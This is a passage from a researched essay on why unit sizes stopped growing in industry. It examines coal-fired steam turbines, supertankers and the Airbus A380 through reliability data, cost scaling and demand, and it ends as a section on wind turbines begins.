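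Thermal efficiency was meanwhile approaching a practical limit. The theoretical limit for the steam cycle was about 48 per cent, and a few plants reached 40, but going further required exotic steels whose cost rose steeply. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, the most efficient plants were also so unreliable that managers went back to ordering less efficient designs they could trust.

As early as 1955, an engineer quoted by Gordon warned in a published discussion of turbine sizes that "size has now outrun progress" in metallurgy. But units kept growing for almost twenty years, so managers who had heard such warnings before had some reason to discount later ones.

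Hirsh thought that most managers failed to recognise the technical problem, or did not want to believe it, and concentrated on finance and public relations instead. Two-thirds of utility managers in 1964 were trained engineers, and many competed to be first with new equipment. But utilities spent only 0.23 per cent of their revenue on research in 1970, so they depended heavily on the manufacturers' judgement. They had also been successful for a long time. Joskow (1989) described the 1950s and most of the 1960s as years of falling prices and excellent profits, when reformers worried that many utilities were too small to use large equipment.

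Long construction times further delayed the reaction to the first problems with supercritical units. These units still made up 63 per cent of new installations in 1970–74, but only 6 per cent in 1981–82.

### Construction costs, outages and the size of the firm

In *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation*, Joskow and Rose (1984) examined the construction costs of more than 400 coal units that entered service between 1960 and 1980. They concluded that utilities had probably abandoned supercritical units because the units performed poorly and expected demand had fallen sharply. High construction costs were not the main reason, even for large units.

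According to Gordon, the version of this study published in 1985 found that average availability between 1969 and 1980 was 82.8 per cent for 100-megawatt units and 62.6 per cent for 900-megawatt units. At Fisher's cost-capacity exponent of 0.84, a 900-megawatt unit would cost 30 per cent less than a 100-megawatt unit per megawatt built, but only 7 per cent less per megawatt available. At an exponent of 0.9, it would cost 6 per cent more per megawatt available.

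Hirsh reported that units above 600 megawatts were out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. Joskow and Rose's averages imply a little over twice as much, perhaps because the two comparisons counted different kinds of outage. Either difference would cancel most of the savings from building larger units.

Their data also help separate the effects of size and steam pressure. Gordon noted that increasing size from 500 to 900 megawatts at ordinary pressure seemed to reduce availability more than moving to supercritical pressure at the same size. Size may therefore have harmed reliability more than pressure did, although the managers complained most about pressure.

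Studies of construction cost alone can miss this trade-off. In *The Size-Reliability Tradeoff and the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, Borum (1989) pointed out that earlier researchers had found savings from size across the whole range of units but had not included reliability. For example, Homer City's owner sought a low price and specified little beyond the basics for two 600-megawatt units completed in 1969. For a 650-megawatt unit completed in 1977, it asked for slower-moving gas, to reduce wear, and boiler tubes with walls a third thicker. A study that compared only size and price would treat the more durable unit as an expensive version of the same product.

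Economists also found limits to economies of scale in whole companies. Christensen and Greene (1976), in *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, compared utilities in 1955 and 1970. In 1955, nearly all utilities could have cut their average cost by generating more. By 1970, most electricity came from utilities so large that further growth would have lowered their average cost very little. Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) replicated the study and found that returns to scale declined between 1955 and 1996. Thompson (1996) likewise found that most utilities would not reduce their average cost by expanding generation.

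These results concern firms, and a firm can exhaust its economies of scale even while larger turbines are still cheaper to run, because it may already own enough of them. Evidence about individual plants came slightly earlier. According to Huettner and Landon (1978), the first studies to find that plants had exhausted their economies of scale appeared in 1973 and 1975. Every earlier study had found savings up to the largest sizes observed, so economists noticed the change no sooner than managers did.

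### Which explanations fit the dates

The oil crisis of 1973 raised fuel prices, slowed the growth of electricity demand and increased the cost of borrowing, within a few years of the last size record. Environmental rules tightened in the same period, and nuclear projects ran over budget. Plant statistics can be used to separate some of these causes because problems inside the plants started before most of them.

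New coal units became less efficient from the late 1960s, even though higher fuel prices should have made utilities want more efficient ones. Fuel prices also rose in Europe and Japan, where Gordon reported that the electricity industry had deteriorated less than in the United States. European manufacturers had designed more cautiously, which fits Hirsh's account, but Europe and Japan also differed from the United States in other ways.

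Breakdowns are the most likely reason that new American plants began to run less than the average plant. New plants had previously run more than the average, but in 1969–71 they had a capacity factor of only 48 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all plants. Slower demand cannot explain these first signs of trouble, because the output of American utilities grew by 6.1 per cent a year between 1968 and 1973, almost exactly as fast as in the previous five years. A utility with spare capacity would also normally idle its old, inefficient plants first.

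After 1973, slower growth in demand is a plausible explanation for why the size record stopped rising. Hirsh and Sovacool put growth in electricity consumption at about 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973 and 2.4 per cent over the next thirty years. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of capacity would need the full output of a new 1,300-megawatt unit in less than two years at 7 per cent growth, but only after more than five years at 2.4 per cent. At the slower rate, even a perfectly reliable 2,000-megawatt unit would have been hard to sell.

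Gordon tried to separate the technical limit from the market limit. He noted that new plants in the late 1940s had two units on average, and argued that utilities would have bought one larger unit if manufacturers could have supplied it cheaply. However, some utilities may have wanted two so that a breakdown would not stop the whole plant. He also reasoned that if weak demand had stopped the growth in size, growth should have resumed when the real price of electricity began to fall after 1983. Growth did not resume, but utilities were opening only a few new steam plants a year by then, too few for a convincing test.

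Environmental regulation is harder to separate from technical trouble. Its main effects date from the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, too late to explain faults in equipment from the early 1960s, but Gordon's results for different fuels suggest that it mattered later. After 1968, new coal plants needed more workers than earlier ones of the same size, while new oil and gas plants continued to need fewer. After adjusting for size and other factors, heat rates also rose only at new coal plants. If size alone had caused the deterioration, large oil and gas plants should have suffered too. Pollution controls affected coal plants most, but coal also leaves ash that clogs and erodes boilers, so the comparison does not show whether regulation or ash was responsible.

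Regulation of prices and profits cannot explain the change by itself, because state commissions had overseen utilities for decades before 1968 and continued to do so afterward. By allowing a return on invested capital, they may even have encouraged large purchases. Regulation may, however, have affected how utilities responded to higher costs.

Nuclear cost overruns cannot directly explain worse performance at coal, oil and gas plants, and Gordon excluded nuclear plants from his data. The overruns could still have reduced orders for large coal units by using up utilities' money or raising customers' prices. Plant records do not include orders that utilities decided not to place.

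There is therefore strong evidence of technical trouble in the late 1960s, when large new units broke down more often while demand was still growing. Technical trouble is a much weaker explanation of why nobody built larger units in later decades, because manufacturers corrected many of the faults. Among Westinghouse units that had completed their first year, the rate of unplanned outages fell from 9 per cent for those shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5 per cent for those shipped in 1980–84. A later analysis in Power Magazine found that coal units of 500 megawatts or more had lower non-fuel running costs per megawatt-hour than smaller ones, although supercritical units cost 12.8 per cent more than other large units on that measure. Two 1,300-megawatt units at the Gavin plant in Ohio, which started in 1974 and 1975, have run for about half a century.

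### Smaller gas turbines and slightly larger coal units

By the time large steam units had become more reliable, utilities faced competition from smaller machines. A 1978 federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, encouraged companies outside the industry to sell electricity. Many used *cogeneration*, generating electricity and then supplying the leftover heat to a factory. These plants were often below 100 megawatts, but they could use more than half of their fuel's energy. They were also quicker to build and put less money at risk when interest rates were high and demand was uncertain. Hirsh and Sovacool reported that cogeneration provided 39 per cent of American capacity by 2002, a figure so high that it probably includes other plants that utilities did not own.

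Gas turbines became the main alternative to large coal units. Hot gas from burning fuel drives the turbine directly, without a boiler. In a *combined-cycle* plant, heat from the exhaust then boils water for a second, steam-driven turbine. The best of these plants now exceed 60 per cent thermal efficiency, well beyond the theoretical limit that Hirsh gave for steam alone. Manufacturers build gas turbines in factories to standard designs, which brings some of the savings from repeat production that custom-built coal units lack.

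Cheaper natural gas strengthened their position. Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026) attributed cheaper gas-fired electricity to hydraulic fracturing and better combined-cycle plants. It argued that some regulated utilities nevertheless kept running coal plants to persuade regulators that the plants were still useful. Old, large units can therefore remain in service after an owner in a competitive market would have closed them.

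Coal technology continued to improve without plants getting bigger. In 2012 a plant in Arkansas became the first in the United States to operate for a sustained period at steam conditions beyond those of ordinary supercritical units. It had a capacity of 650 megawatts, half that of the largest units of the 1970s. Nuclear stations used even larger steam turbines.

A coal unit at Pingshan in China's Anhui province, which started up in the early 2020s, is rated at 1,350 megawatts, 4 per cent more than the American record of 1972. It may not have set a record, however, because Chinese ratings usually include the power a plant uses itself. By that measure, the Mountaineer plant in West Virginia, completed in 1980, generates about 1,420 megawatts, of which it supplies 1,300 to the grid.

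## Supertankers: the size peak of the 1970s and the return to smaller ships

Shipowners expected to earn back the price of a supertanker from freight. They had no public funding and, unlike regulated utilities, no captive customers to cover the cost of a bad purchase. When freight income fell, they stopped ordering supertankers. Tankers therefore show how falling demand can end growth in unit size, although several possible causes occurred within a few years of each other.

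### From 45,000 to 565,000 tonnes

Tankers are usually measured by *deadweight*, the weight of cargo, fuel and stores they can carry. The T2, the standard American tanker of the Second World War, had a deadweight of about 16,000 tonnes, according to Transport Geography's *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker*. *Some Problems and Prospects for Marine Transportation of Oil in the 1970s* (Zannetos, 1973) puts the largest new tanker of 1955 at 45,000 tonnes. By 1976 the record was twelve times as high.

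| Year | Largest tanker | Deadweight, tonnes | Average growth a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | | 45,000 | |
| 1959 | Universe Apollo | just over 100,000 | 22% |
| 1966 | Idemitsu Maru | 206,000 | 11% |
| 1973 | Globtik Tokyo | 484,000 | 13% |
| 1976 | Batillus | 554,000 | 5% |
| about 1980 | Seawise Giant, after lengthening | 565,000 | 0.5% |

Tankers of 200,000 to 320,000 tonnes are called *very large crude carriers* (VLCCs), and bigger ones are *ultra large crude carriers* (ULCCs), though some writers start the ULCC class at 300,000 tonnes. Most orders were for smaller ships. The average tanker on order at the end of 1970 was 116,300 tonnes, according to Maritime Reporter (1971).

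Few people in the trade expected the growth to stop. The speech *Bigger, Bigger . . . Bigger* (Maritime Reporter, 1974), given during the Arab oil embargo, predicted that the largest tanker of 1980 could approach a million tonnes. In November 1973 shipyards had orders for 53 tankers above 400,000 tonnes, including one of 706,000. No yard delivered that ship, and Seawise Giant is still the largest tanker ever built.

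### Why a larger tanker costs less per tonne

The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) models the costs of several sizes of ship, each on a different route, so its published costs per tonne are not directly comparable. The table below compares two of the ships on the same round trip of 8,000 nautical miles, using the Council's prices, speeds and port times.

| Dollars per tonne delivered | 80,000-tonne ship | 240,000-tonne ship |
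|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Fuel | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Crew | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Port charges | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Insurance, repairs, stores and administration | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 10.3 | 6.3 |

The larger ship delivers 2.8 times as much oil a year for 1.7 times the annual cost, so each tonne costs 38 per cent less to deliver. Its purchase price is only 80 per cent higher (a scaling exponent of 0.54), its crew costs 29 per cent more, and it burns 67 per cent more fuel a day.

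Larger hulls save less steel per tonne than the square-cube law suggests. *Segregated Ballast VLCCs* (Kimon, Kiss and Porricelli, 1973) compared designs of about 120,000, 250,000 and 500,000 tonnes. In the basic versions, steel made up about 11 per cent of the loaded ship's weight at all three sizes. In more elaborate versions with double bottoms and sides, steel fell from 17 per cent of the weight at 120,000 tonnes to 15 per cent at 250,000. A longer hull has to resist more bending, much as a larger pressure vessel needs a thicker wall. Much of the fall in price per tonne presumably comes from engines, equipment and labour.

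The savings also shrink as ships grow. *Revealing the Impact of Increased Tanker Size on Shipping Costs* (Bernacki, 2021) gives daily costs for four sizes of tanker in 2010. Cost rises as size to the power 0.41 between 62,500 and 160,000 tonnes, and to the power 0.71 between 160,000 and 260,000 tonnes. If the exponent stayed at 0.71, doubling a ship from 260,000 to 520,000 tonnes would cut the daily cost per tonne by 18 per cent. The saving would be smaller if the exponent kept rising.

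*Tanker cost elasticities revisited* (2010) estimated these economies for 2007 and found them remarkably similar to those of the 1960s and 1970s. It concluded that demand and other considerations determine tanker size. If these economies changed so little, they cannot by themselves explain why ships grew in one decade and shrank in the next.

### The Suez Canal and the boom in orders

The Suez Canal closed in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, and did not reopen until 1975, so tankers sailing from the Persian Gulf to Europe had to go round Africa. The same detour added two weeks to the voyage when ships began avoiding attacks in the Red Sea, according to Argus Media (2024).

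The detour raised costs most for small ships, because ships too deep for the canal were already going round Africa. Suppose the distance to northern Europe is 6,500 nautical miles through the canal and 11,000 round Africa. On the Council's figures, the 80,000-tonne ship would carry oil for about 16 dollars a tonne through the canal, before tolls, and 27 dollars round Africa. The 240,000-tonne ship would carry it round Africa for about 16 dollars a tonne. Closing the canal would therefore make the large ship 41 per cent cheaper than the small one, and reopening it would remove nearly all of that advantage.

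But tankers had started growing before the canal closed. Universe Apollo had passed 100,000 tonnes eight years before the closure, and Aramco World (1966) described how oilmen had chosen larger tankers to meet demand for oil after the Second World War. The first VLCC, Idemitsu Maru, entered service in 1966 to carry oil from the Middle East to Japan, according to Marine Link's *Creating the VLCC* (1999), and that route does not pass through Suez.

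Demand for oil is a better explanation. Zannetos calculated that the world tanker fleet had grown by about 10 per cent a year, from under 40 million deadweight tonnes in 1955 to over 190 million at the end of 1972. At that pace, owners could expect to fill a very large ship soon after it was delivered.

High freight rates also encouraged orders for tankers. In October 1970, shipping a barrel of oil from Iran to Philadelphia on a single-voyage contract cost 3.80 dollars, more than the oil itself. By May 1972 it cost 32 cents. Zannetos explained that high rates bring a rush of orders, and the new ships push rates down when they arrive, so the market can swing widely even if demand grows steadily. He still expected the fleet to grow by about 11 per cent a year and reach 450 million tonnes by the end of 1980.

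By November 1973, tankers on order above 150,000 tonnes totalled at least 119 million tonnes, equal to over 60 per cent of the whole fleet at the end of 1972.

### Two oil shocks and a surplus of ships

Oil exporters raised their prices several-fold in late 1973, and prices jumped again in 1979. Shipping demand depends on distance as well as weight, so analysts measure it in *tonne-miles*. *Review of Maritime Transport 1982* (1983), a survey by the United Nations body UNCTAD, reports that crude oil tonne-miles rose by only 4 per cent a year between 1970 and 1980, then fell by 28 per cent in two years. It attributes the fall to recession, energy conservation, a switch to other fuels, new pipelines and oil production closer to consumers. Shorter voyages were a minor factor at first, since the weight of oil loaded fell by 9.5 per cent in 1981, almost as much as the 11 per cent fall in oil tonne-miles.

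Meanwhile the ships ordered in the boom kept arriving. Maritime Reporter's *H.P. Drewry Reports On The Market For Medium-Sized (70-175,000 DWT) Tankers* projected a fleet of 369 million tonnes in 1980, before any scrapping, by adding the orders outstanding in mid-1976 to the existing fleet. In 1974, each tonne of tanker capacity provided 42,000 tonne-miles of oil transport, according to Maritime Professional's *A Tanker Statistic You May Not Know?*. At that rate, the oil trade would have needed about 224 million tonnes of tankers in 1980. By 1982 it would have needed only 166 million, which was less than the 1972 fleet.

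A surplus of ships can also eliminate the profit from a cost advantage. *The Level and Structure of Single Voyage Freight Rates*, which used data from 1971 to 1976, modelled rates as depending partly on the operating costs of the marginal ship, roughly the most expensive ship to run that customers still need. While that ship is small, the owner of a large one can charge nearly the same rate and keep the saving as profit. Once there are enough large ships to carry most of the oil, their owners compete with each other, and the saving goes to the customer.

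Orders for the largest tankers collapsed after 1973, but the size record kept rising and lagged the end of the boom by about six years. Workers laid the keel of Batillus in May 1975 and finished the last of its three sister ships in December 1979.

### Draught, cargo lots and risk

Kimon and colleagues wrote in 1973 that *draught*, the depth of the hull below the waterline, was often the most severe limit on a tanker's dimensions. A typical 300,000-tonne VLCC has a draught of about 22 metres, and the Batillus class needed 28.5 metres. Two Exxon tankers of just over 500,000 tonnes had a draught of 25.3 metres and could not use the English Channel when loaded. Two American ships of about 405,000 tonnes had to pump some of their oil into smaller vessels before they could enter any port in the continental United States, and this transfer offset part of the saving from their size.

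Buyers also wanted smaller cargoes. According to Marine Link, a common consignment is two million barrels, which fills a tanker of about 275,000 tonnes. Seawise Giant could hold 4.1 million. If doubling a tanker's size cuts the cost per barrel by 18 per cent, a ship that large has to sail more than 82 per cent full to beat a full VLCC. One standard consignment would fill only half of it, so the owner needed two at the same time, for ports that were close together and deep enough.

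These limits existed during the boom, but oil companies could work around them more easily then. Over 80 per cent of oil travelled in ships they owned or had hired for long periods. Until 1973, freight was about half the delivered cost of oil, so the companies had good reason to plan it carefully. Maritime Professional noted that by the 1980s oil cost over 30 dollars a barrel and freight mattered much less.

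Higher oil prices also increased the possible loss on each voyage. At Iran's price in December 1972, a full cargo for Seawise Giant would have been worth about 10 million dollars. At 30 dollars a barrel, it was worth 123 million, and an owner or insurer could lose all of it with one ship. The Batillus class had two propellers, two boilers and two rudders so that a ship could keep going if one failed. Designers could do less to protect ships in war, and an Iraqi air attack in 1988 put Seawise Giant out of service for about three years.

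### Sound ships that lost money

There is strong evidence that the largest tankers were unprofitable. A market survey described in Maritime Reporter's *An Assessment Of The Market For Tankers Of 300,000-DWT And Over* (1977) found that the slump had hurt ultra-large crude carriers (ULCCs) more than any other part of the fleet, in cancelled orders, idle ships and lost profit. The slump eventually reached ships of every kind, and the president of the Union of Greek Shipowners told Time (*Sailing Off the Deep End*) that "a shipowner who doesn't own a ship is in the best position today."

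There is much less evidence that the ships were technically unsound. Yards completed only seven tankers above 500,000 tonnes. Owners sold three of the four Batillus-class ships for scrap between 1983 and 1986, when none was more than ten years old. The fourth, built to essentially the same design, lasted until 2003. The two Exxon ships lasted 25 years and Seawise Giant about 30, though it spent its last years moored as a storage tank. A hull too large to be safe would probably not have lasted that long.

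The American Bureau of Shipping, a *classification society* that sets and checks standards for ships' structures, also reviewed the structural plans for Kimon and colleagues' designs and worked out acceptable dimensions for the steel parts of ships up to 500,000 tonnes. This work was done only on paper, and seven ships are too few to calculate breakdown rates like those for steam turbines. But experienced buyers did not seem worried about the engineering. In 1977, in the middle of the slump, Exxon bought 450,000-tonne tankers and the Norwegian owner Bergesen ordered two of 412,000 tonnes.

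The timing of the early scrapping suggests that the weak market was a cause, since the three French ships were scrapped just after oil shipments fell steeply between 1980 and 1982. Their steam turbines, which all seven of the largest ships had, were another handicap. Greek Shipping Miracle attributes the gradual disappearance of steam-powered tankers to their high fuel consumption after oil prices rose. Some of the early scrapping may therefore have had little to do with size.

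### The 440,000-tonne ships of the 2000s

Owners ordered no more ULCCs for over 20 years. Then, in 2002 and 2003, a Korean yard delivered four tankers of about 442,000 tonnes, now known as the TI class. They were a useful test because they had diesel engines and entered a growing oil market, so two of the possible causes of the earlier failures were absent.

They could not pass through the Suez Canal with cargo, and they were too wide even for the new locks that later opened on the Panama Canal. Within a decade, most of them were being used as floating storage, according to Argus Media. At Bernacki's exponent of 0.71, a ship of this size should cost about 10 per cent less per tonne than a 300,000-tonne VLCC. It has to sail about 90 per cent full to keep that advantage, but a standard cargo of two million barrels would fill less than two-thirds of it.

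Four ships are a small sample, and storage can pay well, so their conversion does not prove that they lost money as tankers. But owners did not build a new generation of ULCCs after them. Tanker owners had settled on ships of around 300,000 tonnes, although container ships kept growing. When the Red Sea attacks lengthened voyages again, tanker owners started ordering again, and they ordered 29 VLCCs between January and late August 2024.

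## Large airliners from the Boeing 747 to the end of the Airbus A380

A larger airliner is cheaper per passenger only if enough people want to fly the same route at the same time. Airlines sell seats on a fixed timetable, so they can't wait for more passengers the way a tanker owner can wait for a second standard cargo, and a seat that is empty at departure earns nothing.

In the 1960s Pan Am asked Boeing for a jet two and a half times the size of the Boeing 707, with a 30 per cent lower cost per seat. The 707 had entered service in October 1958 and the 747 followed in January 1970, so the size of the largest airliner grew by about 8.5 per cent a year. If the 747 met Pan Am's target, a flight cost 1.75 times as much for 2.5 times the seats, which gives a cost exponent of 0.61, very close to the 0.6 of the six-tenths rule.

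The next jump in size came nearly 38 years later and was much smaller. Airbus, Boeing's European rival, delivered the first A380 in October 2007. It had two full-length decks and typically 525 seats. Aerospace Online's *The battle over bigger and better* put the increase at 33 per cent over the 747-400, the version Boeing was then selling. Airbus promised operating costs 15 to 20 per cent below the 747-400's, presumably per seat. Under the six-tenths rule, a third more seats would cut the cost per seat by only about 11 per cent. The rest of the promised saving had to come from newer technology, which designers could also put into smaller aircraft.

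Boeing had considered building such an aircraft jointly with Airbus's partner companies, but they abandoned the study in 1995. Boeing doubted that sales would cover a $15 billion development cost. Airbus went ahead alone and launched the A380 in December 2000, with 50 firm orders.

### Two forecasts of one market

Airbus expected airlines to keep routing passengers through large hub airports. It thought that as traffic grew, congestion and a shortage of new runways would stop airlines from adding enough flights, so they would need bigger aircraft. Boeing expected more direct flights between smaller cities, which would spread passengers over more routes. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing also argued that very large aircraft would do little to relieve congestion because airlines would need extra feeder flights to fill them.

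The table gives the 20-year forecasts that Kingsley-Jones reported in 2000 in *The debate rumbles on over whether there is enough demand*.

| Very large aircraft needed | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft, to 2009 | 360 | 87 |
| Passenger aircraft, 2010–2019 | 875 | 243 |
| Passenger aircraft, total | 1,235 | 330 |
| Freighters | 315 | about 170 |

The forecasts differ less than they appear to, because they define large aircraft differently. Airbus counted every aircraft with more than 400 seats, while Boeing's 330 covers only aircraft of the A380's class. Boeing expected airlines to buy another 410 passenger aircraft of about the 747's size, so the comparable figures are 1,235 for Airbus and 740 for Boeing. The gap had been wider a year earlier, when Aviation Strategy's *Manufacturers agree to disagree on demand for large aircraft* (1999) compared forecasts of 1,924 and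 933 aircraft with at least 400 seats.

Airbus delivered 251 A380s, all for passengers. Boeing built 155 of the 747-8, its last version of the 747, and most of those were freighters. The combined total of 406 is a third of Airbus's forecast for passenger aircraft alone. Adding the 747-400s that Boeing delivered after 2000 would still leave the total far below that forecast. Boeing's forecast of 330 aircraft in the A380's class was closer, but also too high.

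Both companies had a commercial interest in their forecasts. Boeing already sold the 747 and the smaller, twin-engined 777, and offered airlines a stretched 747 as an alternative to the A380. Airbus had no aircraft as large as the 747 and did not want to leave that market to Boeing.

### How full an A380 had to be

The A380 had to fill many more seats than the Boeing 777-300ER, a large twin-engined aircraft of the same period, to use as little fuel per passenger. In level flight, the engines have to overcome drag, which is roughly proportional to weight for aircraft of similar aerodynamic quality, so fuel use per kilometre should be roughly proportional to weight too. The A380's maximum take-off weight is 575 tonnes and the 777-300ER's is 351.5 tonnes, so the A380 should burn about 64 per cent more fuel on the same route.

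If the twin has 365 seats in a standard three-class layout and flies 85 per cent full, it carries 310 passengers. The A380 burns 1.64 times as much fuel, so it must carry 1.64 × 310, or 508, passengers to burn no more fuel per passenger.

Other costs rise less with size than fuel costs do, partly because both aircraft need the same number of pilots. If fuel is 35 per cent of the cost of the twin's flight, and other costs are 30 per cent higher for the A380, the A380's flight costs 0.35 × 1.64 + 0.65 × 1.3 = 1.42 times as much. It then needs 440 passengers to match the twin's total cost per passenger.

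How full that makes the aircraft depends on its seating layout. The Australian airline Qantas has 485 seats on its A380s, according to The Points Guy's *Qantas to retire Airbus A380, reveals new business suites* (2026). Emirates, the Dubai airline that bought almost half of all A380s, has a version with 569 seats and no first class, described in Euro.cz's *Emirates vrací do Prahy největší dopravní letadlo světa*.

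| A380 layout | Seats | Seats filled to match the twin's fuel per passenger | Seats filled to match its total cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas | 485 | 105% | 91% |
| Airbus's typical layout | 525 | 97% | 84% |
| Emirates, without first class | 569 | 89% | 77% |

Qantas is not necessarily worse off than Emirates, because first-class passengers pay much more for the space they take up. The total-cost column depends on the assumption that the A380's other costs are 30 per cent higher. If they were 45 per cent higher, perhaps because four engines need more maintenance than two, the typical layout would have to be 90 per cent full. Under the original assumptions, it would have to be 84 per cent full, or 87 per cent if the price of fuel doubled.

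To match the twin's cost per passenger, the A380 has to carry 130 more people, and the airline may have to cut fares to attract them. If those 130 pay 30 per cent less than the others, the average fare falls by 9 per cent, which could easily be more than the airline's profit margin.

The A380 compares even less well with newer twin-engine airliners. The Airbus A350-1000 has about as many seats as the 777-300ER but a maximum weight of about 320 tonnes. By the same method, an A380 would need about 560 passengers, more than its typical layout can hold, to match the A350-1000's fuel use per passenger. Counting the A350-1000's better engines would raise that number further.

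### Engines, wings, gates and resale

Four engines were once a legal advantage on long ocean routes. Regulators used to keep twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit for approved twins to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, which opened nearly all busy ocean routes to them. Airbus knew this when it launched the A380, but the aircraft was too heavy for any two engines then available.

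Airbus also gave the A380 a wing large enough for a longer, heavier version that it never built. That version would have spread the wing's weight and cost over more seats. Instead, every airline that flew the A380 paid to carry some structure it did not need.

The A380's wings span almost 80 metres, about 15 more than the 777-300ER's, so it can use only gates and taxiways with enough room for them. Airports that wanted passengers to reach the upper deck directly also had to install extra boarding bridges. When demand fell on an A380's usual route, the airline could not easily move it to another city, because far fewer airports could handle it than could handle a twin-engine airliner.

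The same restrictions left few buyers for used A380s. If an airline pays 200 million dollars for an aircraft and resells it after 12 years for 60 million, ownership costs 11.7 million dollars a year, ignoring interest. If it can get only 10 million, ownership costs 15.8 million a year, over a third more. By August 2025 owners had scrapped 24 A380s, none more than 18 years old. Emirates is the main buyer of the remaining aircraft. According to Up in the Sky's *Nog meer A380's voor Emirates* (2026), it bought 29 that it was already flying when their leases ended.

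### Late deliveries and lost money

Airbus planned to spend 9.5 billion euros, or 10.7 billion dollars, on developing the A380. It later put the cost at 15 billion euros. Outside estimates were higher, and Wings Magazine's *Airbus to cease A380 production* (2019) repeated a figure of 25 billion dollars.

Wiring caused much of the trouble. Each aircraft contained about 530 kilometres of it, and airlines wanted many different cabin layouts. Engineers in Germany and Spain used an older version of the design software than those in France and Britain, and Airbus struggled to combine their work. Deliveries slipped by about two years. Airbus then concentrated on the passenger version and froze work on the freighter. Customers cancelled 20 of the 27 freighter orders and converted the other seven to passenger aircraft.

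Airbus's financial controller expected to win at least half of sales, according to Kingsley-Jones's article. Spread over half of the passenger forecast, or about 620 aircraft, the planned development cost was about 17 million dollars each. Spreading 25 billion dollars over 251 aircraft gives about 100 million each. The overrun and the shortfall in sales contributed almost equally to this sixfold increase, so neither better engineering management nor a better forecast would have been enough alone.

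France, Germany and Britain shared the risk of the A380 by lending Airbus 3.5 billion euros to start the programme, and repayable advances eventually reached 5.9 billion. In 2018 the World Trade Organization ruled that some of this support was an improper subsidy. The A380's launch is therefore weak evidence that private investors alone would have paid for an aircraft of this size. Government help can also affect what airlines pay. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, an economic study of large airliners, estimated that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited subsidies.

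In February 2019, Emirates cut its total A380 order from 162 to 123 and ordered 70 smaller twin-engine jets from Airbus. Airbus (2019) announced that it had no substantial A380 backlog left and would stop deliveries in 2021. Boeing delivered the last 747, a freighter, in 2023.

### Whether size was to blame

The A380's poor sales do not show how much its size mattered, because it also differed from its competitors in other ways. It had four engines and an oversized wing, it arrived late, and twin-engine airliners with newer engines followed within a few years. The passenger version of the 747-8 also sold poorly, but it too had four engines, so its sales do not separate the effect of size from that of engine count.

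Two smaller Airbus models allow a more controlled comparison. In 1987 Airbus launched the twin-engined A330 and the four-engined A340 together, with similar cabins and many shared parts. It built 377 A340s before ending production in 2012, and had built 1,678 A330s by October 2026. Size cannot explain that difference. The two aircraft differed in range, and later versions of the A340 were longer, but the comparison suggests that having four engines lost the A380 many sales.

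Size was still indirectly responsible, because an aircraft that heavy needed four engines. A future aircraft of the same size might need fewer if it had more powerful engines or a lighter structure. Twin-engined airliners are already getting larger. Boeing's delayed 777-9 is longer than the 777-300ER, and Up in the Sky reports that Emirates wants a version five metres longer still, with about 50 more seats.

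Only 14 customers bought the A380, so most airlines did not want an aircraft with about 500 seats at the prices and running costs on offer. The sales record does not give a reliable estimate of the cheapest size for an airliner, which depends on the technology and the route.

### The A380 in 2026

Airbus was right about some airports. At a crowded airport, each flight needs a *slot*, which is permission to land or take off at a set time. An airline that cannot get another slot can still add 160 seats by replacing a 365-seat twin-engine aircraft with a 525-seat A380. British Airways, whose main base is crowded London Heathrow, still flies 12 A380s and has no plans to retire them soon.

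Emirates keeps its A380s for a different reason. It brings passengers from many cities together at its Dubai hub, much as Airbus expected other airlines to do at theirs, and has terminals there designed for the A380. It is spending billions of dollars refitting its fleet and plans to fly A380s until the early 2040s, according to Infostart's *A Szuperjumbó alkonya* (2026).

Several airlines also brought A380s back from storage after the pandemic. Amar Ujala's *ए-380 की विदाई शुरू* (2026) attributes this to the recovery in travel and to late deliveries of new aircraft, above all Boeing's 777X family. Because these airlines already had the A380s, they could justify flying them again if they expected fares to cover the operating costs. To justify buying a new A380, they would have needed enough extra income to cover its purchase price as well.

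Counts of the remaining A380 fleet differ. Boursorama's *Avènement et déclin de l'Airbus A380, le plus gros avion du monde* gives 196 in service in July 2026, including 116 at Emirates, based on Airbus's figures. Infostart gives 171, down from a peak of more than 230, and counts 101 in use at Emirates with others in reserve. Much of the gap is probably due to how the two sources count reserve aircraft.

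In August 2026 Qantas announced that it would start retiring its ten A380s in mid-2028, four years earlier than planned. Boursorama reports that the airline expects this to improve its cash flow by about 300 million Australian dollars over four financial years, mostly through lower maintenance spending. Parts have become harder to obtain since production ended, so the small number of aircraft built may be part of the reason for each retirement. An analyst at the aviation data company Cirium, quoted in Blick's *Auch Qantas gibt den Riesenflieger Airbus A380 auf*, expects Emirates to be the last airline to fly the A380.

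Emirates flew about 16 per cent fewer A380 flights in July 2026 than a year before, but International Business Times' *Emirates Cuts A380 Flights 16 Percent in July* attributed the drop to refits, maintenance and the late 777X rather than retirement. In November the airline said it would buy at least 100 new-generation A380s if Airbus developed one, according to ch-aviation's *Emirates pressures Airbus to develop next-gen A380*. Unless other airlines also ordered it, Airbus would again depend on Emirates, whose cancellation of 39 aircraft ended the original programme.

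## Wind turbines: larger machines, defects and manufacturers' losses

Wind turbines are still setting size records, long after tankers and airliners stopped. But European and American manufacturers lost billions while their machines grew, and some of their executives have publicly called for a pause. Chinese manufacturers have kept building bigger turbines.

### Why developers wanted bigger turbines

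A turbine's *rating* is the most power it can generate, in megawatts. The power it can take from a given wind is proportional to the area its blades sweep, so doubling the rotor's diameter quadruples that power.

At sea, every turbine also needs a foundation, a cable connection and visits from expensive ships. PES, a trade magazine, cites the high cost of installing each turbine as a reason for longer offshore blades. A 1,000-megawatt wind farm needs 100 turbines of 10 megawatts but only 50 of 20 megawatts. The developer saves money on foundations as long as each larger one costs less than twice as much as a smaller one.

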